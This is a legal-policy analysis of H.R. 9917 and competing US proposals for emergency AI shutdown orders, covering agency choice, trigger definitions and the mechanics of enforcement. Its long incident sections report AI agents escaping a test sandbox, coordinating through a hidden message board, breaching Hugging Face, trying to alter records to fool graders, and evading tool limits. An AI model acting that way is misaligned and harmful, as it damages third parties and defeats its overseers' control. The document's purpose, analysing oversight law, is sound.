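The vacancy matters legally because H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to act "through the Director". An acting director can normally do the director's work, but federal law limits who may serve and for how long, and a company with billions at stake would check whether those limits had been met. In 2020 several federal judges found that Chad Wolf was not, or was probably not, lawfully serving as acting Secretary of Homeland Security, and they blocked policies issued under him. A drafter could avoid this problem by naming a deputy who may act whenever the director's post is empty.

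The President's attitude to CISA is another difficulty. A person familiar with his thinking told Axios that he associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA may therefore find it hard to resist the White House or to get its attention with a real warning.

The most serious weakness is technical. CISA has no unit that tests frontier models, and the House bill authorises no money to create one, although CISA would have 90 days to write the rules. DHS already has some role in testing, since the June executive order made it one of the agencies designing the classified tests of hacking ability. But those tests are done before release and measure what a model can do. After an incident, officials must work out from a company's logs whether an agent has escaped, whether it is still running and whether cutting off one account would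 be enough. CISA's investigators know how to trace an intruder through a network, but they would need help from experts at Commerce to judge why a model behaved as it did.

### What "in consultation with" requires

To supply the missing knowledge, H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to determine that a covered incident has occurred "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. In ordinary legal usage, this means that DHS must ask for their views and genuinely consider them before it decides, but it need not follow them. When Congress wants to give an official a veto, it usually writes "with the concurrence of".

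The clause sets no deadline for a reply, requires nothing in writing and does not make DHS tell Congress if Commerce disagrees. A ten-minute phone call to each official might satisfy it. It names the Secretary of Commerce, not CAISI, so CAISI's testers contribute only if the Commerce Department asks them to.

The consultation requirement also covers only whether an incident has occurred. The next part of the sentence lets the Secretary choose the response and does not require consultation on that choice. DHS could therefore agree with Commerce that an agent had pursued an unintended goal, then order a full shutdown without asking whether suspending three accounts would stop it. Choosing the response needs a technical opinion at least as much as deciding whether an incident has occurred.

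A few changes would fix most of this without giving CAISI a veto. The law could require CAISI to give DHS a written opinion on both the incident and the response within, say, 12 hours. DHS could act without the opinion if the danger were too urgent to wait for it, but would afterwards have to send Congress the opinion and explain any departure from it.

### Commerce and the FRONTIER Act

Commerce already has staff who test AI models and staff who write orders, though they work in separate offices. Taft notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models to CAISI for security testing. The June letter showed that BIS can bind a company quickly without having to explain much. Given current capacity, Commerce could probably run an emergency-stop system sooner than DHS.

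The Commerce Department's independence from AI companies is more doubtful. Promoting American business is part of its mission, and CAISI relies on developers to share their models voluntarily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint in which OpenAI proposed a strengthened CAISI as the government's leading institution for frontier AI. A company may sincerely prefer CAISI because it understands the company's products best, but drafters should ask whether CAISI's dependence on the company's goodwill is also a reason. Developers might become less open with CAISI if its findings could lead to their products being shut down, although that risk has existed since June.

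CAISI also has no statute of its own, so a Commerce Secretary could reorganise or close it. An earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have written CAISI into law with a director appointed by the Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also have required CAISI to certify outside auditors of AI companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

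The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give those regulatory tasks to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, but the bill states that the Under Secretary's agreement is not required. H.R. 9917 leaves readers to infer the same point.

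The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. That avoids the kind of vacancy CISA has had, but it also means the only official the Secretary must consult owes him the job. The bill does not require him to consult DHS or the intelligence agencies, a strange omission for legislation about cyberattacks and weapons.

The bill does better on early warning. The largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed auditor with access to unredacted records. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. H.R. 9917 gives the company 15 days to report an incident that has already happened. Even 72 hours is a long time if agents are loose on the internet, but the warning would come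 from someone other than the developer.

The FRONTIER Act also addresses the problem of officials choosing whichever power has the fewest safeguards. Section 8 would be the only power any federal official, including the President, could use to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other action taken on that ground. The first order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

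This clause is weak because it depends on the official's reason for acting. In his June letter, Lutnick gave foreign military intelligence as his reason, and an official could presumably do the same again. A company would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk had been a substantial part of the motive.

The clause could also block orders under H.R. 9917. It provides that no other law authorises such an action unless that law "expressly refers to this section", and H.R. 9917 does not. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company could argue that a DHS order against a runaway model was unenforceable because the danger was an imminent catastrophe. A court might let the later law prevail, but its ruling could come too late during an attack. Congress should enact only one of the two powers, or specify in each bill when the other applies.

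The choice of department also affects which committees write the law and oversee its use. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), while H.R. 9917 went to the Homeland Security Committee.

### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI systems. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers could not deploy an advanced system commercially until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The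 programme would have to begin within 90 days, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). The Senate has taken no recorded action on the bill since sending it to the Commerce Committee in September 2025.

This is mainly a process for approving models before release. It would give the department detailed knowledge of a model before anything went wrong, which neither House bill guarantees DHS. But it is a poor substitute for an emergency order, because a model that passed the tests could still go out of control months later.

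A House bill from July 2026 would place a related programme in the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear arsenal. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's purpose as creating an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program".

The case for the Department of Energy rests on its 17 national laboratories, which employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to findings in the Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The laboratories have classified supercomputers and long experience with secret weapons work. Few other places in government could safely test whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear device. The department also keeps nuclear emergency teams on call and can order power companies to run plants in an emergency. In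 2025 it used that authority to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates, so it has experience issuing compulsory orders, including politically contested ones.

However, most of those 40,000 people do not study frontier models, and a large laboratory is not an emergency response office. The department seems better suited to advise on nuclear and other weapons risks than to give the order. Responding to a hacked hospital or bank would be far from its usual work.

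### The intelligence agencies and the President

The NSA has the strongest claim to expertise in hacking, and it works around the clock. It already decides which models the voluntary framework covers. It may also be the only agency that can quickly tell whether a foreign intelligence service is behind an incident. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) describes a House bill that would have the NSA plan how to protect AI technology from theft, but without regulatory authority.

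That limit is sensible because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and its main work is foreign intelligence and protecting national security systems. It keeps its methods secret, so a company might never see the evidence behind its order. Many people would also object to a military spy agency closing a service they use. The Director of National Intelligence is no better placed to give the order, because that office coordinates other agencies and has little operational staff. Both are more useful as sources of evidence for a civilian department that has to explain its decision.

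The President could act fastest and settle any dispute between departments. But he has no technical staff of his own and is the official most likely to have a public quarrel with a developer. The Supreme Court also held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal decisions. A company would therefore find an order from him harder to contest unless the new law provided its own review. Having a cabinet secretary sign the order would also add a step, and perhaps a written record, between the President wanting a shutdown and the shutdown itself.

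### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until this summer, the obvious way to limit political influence was a commission whose members the President could not dismiss without cause. The Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so the President must be able to remove officers who exercise it.

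The Court did not fully define executive power, but it said that an agency exercises that power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Ordering a company to switch off its model is a clear example. A commission could still give that order, but the President could fire its members at will, as he fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. In *Trump v. Cook*, it held 5–4 that the government was unlikely to succeed in its attempt to remove a governor (DLA Piper, 2026). Jones Day (2026) calls the surviving protection narrow and traces it to the tradition of independent monetary policy. An AI commission would have no such tradition. The dissenters listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a natural model for an AI regulator, among the bodies whose leaders the President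 could now remove.

Congress might be able to protect a lower-ranking official from removal, such as a chief technical examiner whom a Secretary appoints. The Court left open whether Congress may still protect these "inferior officers" and civil servants. A drafter could include this protection, but should write the law so that the shutdown power survives if a court strikes the protection down.

Congress can still make a commission follow procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests a quorum rule, or a supermajority vote that would require support from a member of the minority party. It warns that such rules could prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. That objection is nearly decisive for an emergency body. If an order needed four votes out of five, a President who fired two members could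 not force an order through, but he could stop the commission from issuing any, even against a model that was attacking a power grid.

A commission also takes time to build. The Senate must confirm its members, who must then hire staff and get access to intelligence. Congress should not rely on a commission for the first hours of an emergency, but it might be well suited to reviewing long-lasting orders later, when public votes and a range of views are worth some delay.

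### A court acting on an agency's application

A court is now the only candidate with strong protection from the White House. The President cannot dismiss federal judges, and they routinely issue binding orders to companies. If a court gave the order, DHS or Commerce would present its evidence, and a judge would decide whether the company had to shut down the AI system.

Judges can rule on a shutdown order at night, but they cannot test a model. In the first hour they might hear only from the government, and a judge who knows little about AI would have reason to defer to the only technical witness. Requiring judicial approval would then delay the shutdown without adding much scrutiny.

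Surveillance law offers a workable compromise. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve foreign intelligence surveillance before going to a special court, but must apply to that court within seven days. California's rule on cutting phone service works similarly, with a six-hour limit. An AI law could let an agency issue a short order on its own but require a judge's approval to extend it. By then, the company would have had time to answer the evidence. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, DHS can ask the Attorney General to sue over a violation, but an order can stay in force without a judge's approval.

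### One signature or two

A single decision-maker is faster, and the public knows whom to blame. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the same idea in *Slaughter*, quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If two secretaries must sign, each can claim to have relied on the other's expertise. One of them may also be hard to reach, or serving in an acting post that a court later finds invalid.

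The argument for requiring two signatures is that one official may approve a shutdown by mistake. Suppose that each of two officials would approve a shutdown in 10 percent of false alarms and refuse one in 10 percent of real emergencies. If their errors were independent, requiring both to approve would cut mistaken shutdowns from 10 percent of false alarms to 1 percent, but it would raise missed emergencies from 10 percent to 19 percent. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both officials would probably read the same CAISI report and share its errors.

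Requiring the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Commerce to both sign a shutdown order gives limited protection against political pressure, because the President can dismiss either of them. A second signature makes pressure more visible, since firing a cabinet secretary attracts more attention than a phone call, but only a court could refuse the order independently of the President.

A shutdown order should probably need more approval the longer it lasts. In the first days, when a missed emergency may be much worse than a brief mistaken pause, the Secretary of Homeland Security should be able to act alone, if the order is short and CAISI's opinion goes on the record. After that, the order should lapse unless the Secretary of Commerce agrees in writing to continue it, based on CAISI's tests, and a judge approves. CISA would then only have to receive the alarm and reach the company, which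 it could plausibly do soon, and would not have to become a frontier-model laboratory in 90 days. If Congress will not pay to rebuild CISA even that far, Commerce should issue the first order, with DHS as the second signatory.

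## Defining the events that allow an order

The law has to state when an agency may use an emergency-stop power, whichever agency holds it. The text of H.R. 9917 does this by listing four kinds of covered incident. Early descriptions of the bill gave looser tests that the text does not use. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) described a power over models "that the government deems too dangerous", and the release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu referred to systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

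The text Lieu's office published is a draft dated 13 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives recorded the bill's introduction ten days later under the same title and statement of purpose, but the wording of the introduced version may differ. The draft predates the news of the breach its sponsors cite, which Hugging Face announced on 16 July and OpenAI connected to its own agents on 20 July. The breach helped the sponsors argue for the bill, but it can't have shaped the draft's definitions, which fit it badly.

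### Four kinds of covered incident

The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives covers these events when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- **Interference with a shutdown:** sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system.
- **Death or damage:** conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
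- **Concealment:** the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control:** the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the death-or-damage trigger requires any harm. The sponsors presumably wanted officials to be able to act before anyone died, which is sensible, since a model that disables its own off switch is alarming even if it has hurt nobody. But the other three triggers also have no minimum level of seriousness. To stop DHS from shutting down a major service over something trivial, the draft relies on a separate rule that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

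Loss of control is the broadest trigger. The draft gives four examples: disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure or other high stakes are involved, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. It introduces them with "including", so they do not limit the definition. The text does not require any risk, although Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarised the trigger as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. A shopping assistant that starts steering customers towards one brand of shoes could therefore qualify.

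The phrase "developer or operator" is also ambiguous. If a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, the criminal intends the attack but the developer does not. The draft does not specify whether a customer counts as an operator. The death-or-damage trigger covers most serious misuse if it requires only that the developer did not intend the result, but it could exclude attacks that a human planned if it requires that neither the developer nor the operator intended it.

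DHS must find that one of these events "has occurred". A loss of control can occur well before any damage, so DHS can still act early. For example, if an agent has started breaking into a water utility against its operator's instructions, DHS need not wait for the water supply to fail.

The past tense matters more when a model has not yet misbehaved outside the laboratory. A company's tests might show that a model already used in hospitals will sabotage its monitoring under certain conditions. The test result would not count because the bill excludes structured testing, and nothing would yet have gone wrong in the hospitals. DHS would have strong evidence of danger but no power to order a restriction.

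Other parts of the draft address incidents that have not yet occurred. DHS must consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, and companies must be able to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as posing such a risk. But these clauses describe abilities that companies must maintain, while the clause on emergency orders mentions only incidents that have occurred. A court might well treat this difference as deliberate.

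### Which companies and models count

The bill's $100 million computing threshold depends on prevailing US cloud prices as DHS determines them, not on what the company paid. The draft does not specify whether to use prices from the time of training or the time of the incident. If DHS used prices from the time of the incident, a model trained with $110 million of computing would fall below the threshold after a 10 percent price cut, although it would be just as dangerous.

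The revenue test is a bigger problem, because the $500 million must come "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a new model can't qualify in the year of its launch. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025 and could not meet the test before January 2027. Developers often replace their leading models within a year, so the law might not cover a model for most of the time it is on sale.

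DHS could respond that, under federal law, a singular word in a statute generally includes the plural, so a court could add up the revenue from all of a company's covered systems. Anthropic and OpenAI would then qualify through their older models. This is probably the better reading, but a company facing a shutdown would have a strong incentive to argue for the other one. Neither reading covers a well-funded laboratory that trains a very capable model but sells nothing.

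CISA could fix much of this by rule. When it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, it must consider the burden on small businesses, a company's potential to advance capabilities relevant to national security, and how developers make their weights available. It could, for example, count recent months of revenue or set a lower threshold for models with strong hacking abilities. It could not cover a company that offers its system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, because the statute exempts such companies.

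The rulemaking power does not cover the four kinds of incident, the meaning of loss of control or the exclusion for testing. DHS could issue guidance on what "structured testing" means, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can therefore set approximate dollar thresholds, but it has to define the events correctly in the statute itself.

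### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The breach began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. One of them, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was meant to be highly persistent and good at working with other agents. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network.

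Agents had started misusing Artifactory, a package service, during training. On 12 May, one left a note there asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Others found the notes and wrote their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI's August technical report says that an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time, but that the leaders who later handled the incident did not recognize the significance of the messages.

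OpenAI then missed two more chances. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity took Artifactory down. The security team rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July.

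The agents got back on the internet the next day through another flaw, and they built a new message board by writing messages into folder names. Many of them were stuck. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might also hold the answers.

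On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their passwords and then run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials for the company's internal network and messaging system.

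None of this improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the answer but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, using AI to sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and reported the attack to law enforcement.

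OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert showed that agents were attacking OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator control of a group of servers. OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July investigators matched credentials the agents had taken to ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and OpenAI told the public the next day. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but found another copy still in use on 29 July.

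### Why the breach may fall outside the bill

A company lawyer would start with the exclusion for testing, because the agents were taking a test throughout and OpenAI (2026) called the event a security incident "during model evaluation". DHS could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which hardly describes someone else's production servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. The wording therefore favors the company, though DHS has the more sensible reading, because a law on runaway AI should not exempt a system that escapes during a test.

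The bill also has a size test based on revenue, and neither OpenAI model earned anything in 2025. OpenAI never offered the main research model to customers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, reached the general public on 9 July. If DHS may count revenue from all of OpenAI's covered systems, the company is still covered; otherwise, the bill did not apply to OpenAI for either model.

Even without these two obstacles, DHS would have to identify a trigger. Nobody died, and nobody has published a damage estimate anywhere near $100 million. OpenAI did not report that the agents resisted being shut down. The agents did sometimes try to erase or alter records of their work to fool the automated grader, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors saw. A company could argue that a failed attempt at concealment does not count as concealment. On that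 reading, the trigger would rarely be of use during an incident, because successful concealment is hard for anyone to report.

The remaining event, loss of control, is hard to apply because of the word "goal". OpenAI wanted its agents to solve ExploitGym, and they broke into Hugging Face to do so. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, but the agents were arguably still pursuing the goal it had given them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later described its incidents in similar terms, calling the models' actions misaligned but writing that they "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given".

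DHS could reply that OpenAI's goal was to see whether agents could find flaws themselves, and that stealing the answers is a different goal. Some agents also drifted from their own tasks towards gaining access and collecting passwords for the group. A judge might accept this argument, but the government should not have to settle questions about intention before acting against agents that have taken over another company's servers.

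### Jailbreaks, web forms and small deceptions

The June dispute over Claude Fable 5 would also fall outside the bill. A jailbroken model does what its user asks, so it is hard to call a jailbreak a loss of control, and Amazon's researchers were probably doing structured testing as well. Lieu cites the dispute to show that officials need a better tool, but under the bill they would still have needed export law to act.

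On the public evidence about that jailbreak, this matters little. But a worse jailbreak could let thousands of people write working attacks on hospitals, and the bill would give DHS no clear power over the model until those attacks had killed 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. Even then, DHS's power would depend on how a court interpreted "developer or operator".

Anthropic's October disclosures raise the opposite problem. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic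 said the cases had minimal real-world impact and rated them much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

Neither Anthropic nor the White House needed an emergency-stop power to respond. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House told AI companies to secure their systems.

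Under the bill, whether the same behaviour counted would depend on what Anthropic's staff were doing. The exclusion would apply if Claude used a link shortener to evade a limit during a test, but not if it did so while helping an employee with ordinary research. In the second case, DHS could argue that Claude had got around a safety restriction without permission. A company could again reply that Claude's goal, fetching the page, was what the employee wanted. But a court that rejected this defence to cover the Hugging Face breach would have trouble accepting it for link shorteners, because the definition has no test of severity to separate the two cases.

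Concealment has the same weakness. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file by mistake and leaves the deletion out of the log that a monitoring program checks. Nobody is in danger, but the event is a covered incident because the agent has concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. Such behaviour is rare, but heavy use could still produce many cases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, puts clearly dishonest behaviour at under 0.0002 percent of the model's responses and circumvention of restrictions at under 0.01 percent. In a billion responses, that could mean up to 2,000 dishonest ones and 100,000 circumventions. Most would presumably be minor, and many would not meet the bill's definitions, but someone would have to check which ones did.

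Any order over the deleted file would probably be disproportionate. The draft also excuses trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but that clause covers only breaches of the company's own duties. A trivial act by its AI system can still be a covered incident. An administration looking for leverage over a developer would find a qualifying event in almost any month's logs, and the company would have to rely on arguing that the order was disproportionate.

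### Finding out in time

DHS cannot order a shutdown in response to an incident it doesn't know about. The bill requires companies to keep an off switch, but it does not require them to monitor their systems for covered incidents. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors poorly has fewer incidents to report.

In the Hugging Face breach, the reporting deadline would have depended heavily on how "aware" was interpreted. If the reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on 4 August, after the company had stopped all training and use of the main model. If it began on 27 June, when responders saw the message board but let the test continue, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. If the internal team's observations in late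 May were enough, the report would have been due in about the second week of June. The draft does not specify whose knowledge counts, or whether someone who sees the facts must also understand what they mean.

OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection, so a deadline matters mainly for slower companies. In October, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* described how Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. A 15-day limit that starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident would have done little to shorten a delay in detection.

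The victim of an attack may be the first to know about it but not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and still could not identify the model. If Hugging Face had asked DHS for a shutdown order on 16 July, DHS would not have known which company to send the order to. Under the bill, DHS could subpoena every large developer to find out whether its agents had contacted Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not know the answer that day either.

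Better monitoring might have helped more than a faster order. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A drafter could require such monitoring for internal models as well as public ones, along with a short first notice to DHS within 24 hours of a serious alert and a full report within 15 days. DHS would receive many false alarms, and CISA would need staff to read the notices at night.

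The draft exempts companies' nonpublic reports from freedom of information laws. This should make companies more candid, but it would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether DHS ignored a warning. Congress is considering a separate reporting bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). If both bills advance, their definitions should match, so that companies do not have to classify the same event in two ways during an emergency.

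### Alternative wording

H.R. 9917 uses the same definition for the events companies must report and the events that allow an order. Reporting works best when it includes small warnings such as the notes in Artifactory, but only a serious event should allow the government to switch off a service that millions of people use. Congress could keep the current list for reporting, let companies report minor events in monthly totals, and write a narrower trigger for orders. The table lists the main options for that trigger.

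| Change to the bill | What it would do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow an order when an incident "has occurred, is occurring or is imminent" | Let DHS act on strong test results about a model already in use | Officials could act on a prediction that the company has little chance to disprove |
| Count a test if it affects outside people or systems without their consent | Cover the Hugging Face breach | Companies might make tests of dangerous abilities less realistic |
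| Define loss of control by unauthorised actions instead of unintended goals | End the argument over what the agents "really" wanted | Developers would need clear records of what each agent may do |
| Require serious harm or a substantial risk of it | Exclude link shorteners and deleted files | DHS would have to judge severity on early, incomplete evidence |
| Add up revenue from all covered systems over the latest four quarters | Cover new models from established companies | A laboratory that sells nothing would still escape |

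The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to write a forward-looking definition. It distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. An automatically generated entry in its monitor, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), classifies the breach as an incident because it harmed property. The "could plausibly" standard suits a database but is too weak for a shutdown, because almost any capable model could plausibly contribute to harm.

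The Hawley-Blumenthal bill on AI evaluation (S. 2938) uses a broader definition. According to a summary by CongressDocket, an "adverse AI incident" under the bill includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, the risk that an adversary will turn a system into a weapon, significant erosion of civil liberties or markets, scheming behaviour, and attempts at any of these. That list would cover nearly every case in this section, including the June jailbreak. An official who disliked a chatbot's effect on the news business could also call it an erosion of markets.

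A more workable trigger might let DHS issue an order when it has reasonable grounds to believe both that a covered system has acted, is acting or is about to act outside the authority its developer and operator gave it, and that this has caused or is likely to cause serious harm. The statute could define serious harm as death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, or substantial unauthorised control of another organisation's computers. It should also state that testing is no defence once the effects reach outsiders who did not agree to take part.

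The Hugging Face breach would meet this test by 11 July, when agents ran their own commands on the company's servers. The link shorteners, the web form and the deleted file would not meet it. Anthropic's case of Claude running commands on a server would be borderline, and the outcome would depend on how much control Claude gained and for how long. If DHS relied only on an imminent danger, the statute could limit it to brief, partial measures, such as suspending particular accounts or cutting off agents' internet access.

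This wording would not cover deliberate misuse, because a criminal's agent may do exactly what the criminal authorised. Congress could add a trigger for a model that gives many people a new and serious means of attack that its safeguards fail to block. Officials would then have to show what the model adds to the tools attackers already have, a point the government and Anthropic disputed in June. Without that trigger, the next Commerce Secretary worried about a jailbreak will probably send another export letter.

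## Carrying out a shutdown order

Carrying out a shutdown order means running commands on particular servers, some of which may belong to other companies. The U.S. House of Representatives draft of H.R. 9917 would require every covered company to be able to take four actions, but it would only require CISA to consider ordering the milder ones.

| Action | What changes for users | Status in the draft |
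|---|---|---|
| Throttle the system | Answers come more slowly, or fewer people can use it | CISA must consider it |
| Disable a capability | The model still answers but cannot, for example, browse the web | CISA must consider it |
| Move to a backup or an earlier version | Dependent services continue on something else | CISA must consider it |
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | Only the suspended activity ends | The company must be able to do it |
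| End user access | Customers lose the model, but the company's staff may keep it | The company must be able to do it |
| Stop inference | The model produces no answers for anyone | The company must be able to do it |
| Shut down | Unclear, because the draft does not define the step | The company must be able to do it |

The draft does not explain how shutting down a system differs from stopping inference or from "suspending" the system, another step CISA must consider. A company could stop answering requests and report that it had complied, while DHS expected it to also remove the weights from its servers. CISA must publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, but they are due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rules.

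An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. This wording leaves out the harm the order itself would cause. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the draft does not expressly require the Secretary to consider it before signing an order. A court might treat considering that risk as part of proportionality. Congress could settle the question by adding the requirement to the text.

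### The 2023 paper on deployment corrections

The draft calls its list of milder steps a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The term appears to come from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. *Deployment Corrections* uses it for the restrictions a developer can impose when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It describes five kinds: restrictions on who may use the model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, and finally shutdown. A developer could combine them to suit the danger. For example, filtering the model's answers might stop it from giving out pathogen designs, while a limit on requests would slow a disinformation campaign.

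Much of the paper is about preparation. The developer should identify in advance the customers whose sudden loss of service could endanger people, and agree with each of them on a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer could also keep an allowlist of essential customers who stay connected when everyone else loses access. It should warn safety-critical customers first, and its contracts should allow for the interruption. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that CISA could coordinate the fallbacks where critical infrastructure is involved.

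Their three hypothetical cases show how these measures can fail. In the first, a company limits requests from everyone except its essential customers, and this works. In the second, the company withdraws its model completely because attackers could break into the allowlisted accounts and continue from them.

The third case begins at 1 am, when about 15 percent of requests start producing unrelated answers. One copy of the model has been hijacking other customers' requests to gain more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers, who keep getting faulty answers while staff look for the cause. By 5 am, staff work out that something has tampered with the requests, and the team leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. The company then refuses to bring back earlier models until it knows whether they can behave the same way.

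The invented cases show that an essential customer may be worse off with a faulty model than with none, and that going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version doesn't have the same fault. Because the cases are invented, they can't show how often such problems would arise.

The paper was about companies acting voluntarily, and it warned that a careful company could lose customers to a less careful one. A compulsory order would only partly reduce that problem, because customers might still move to a competitor even if the company told them it had no choice.

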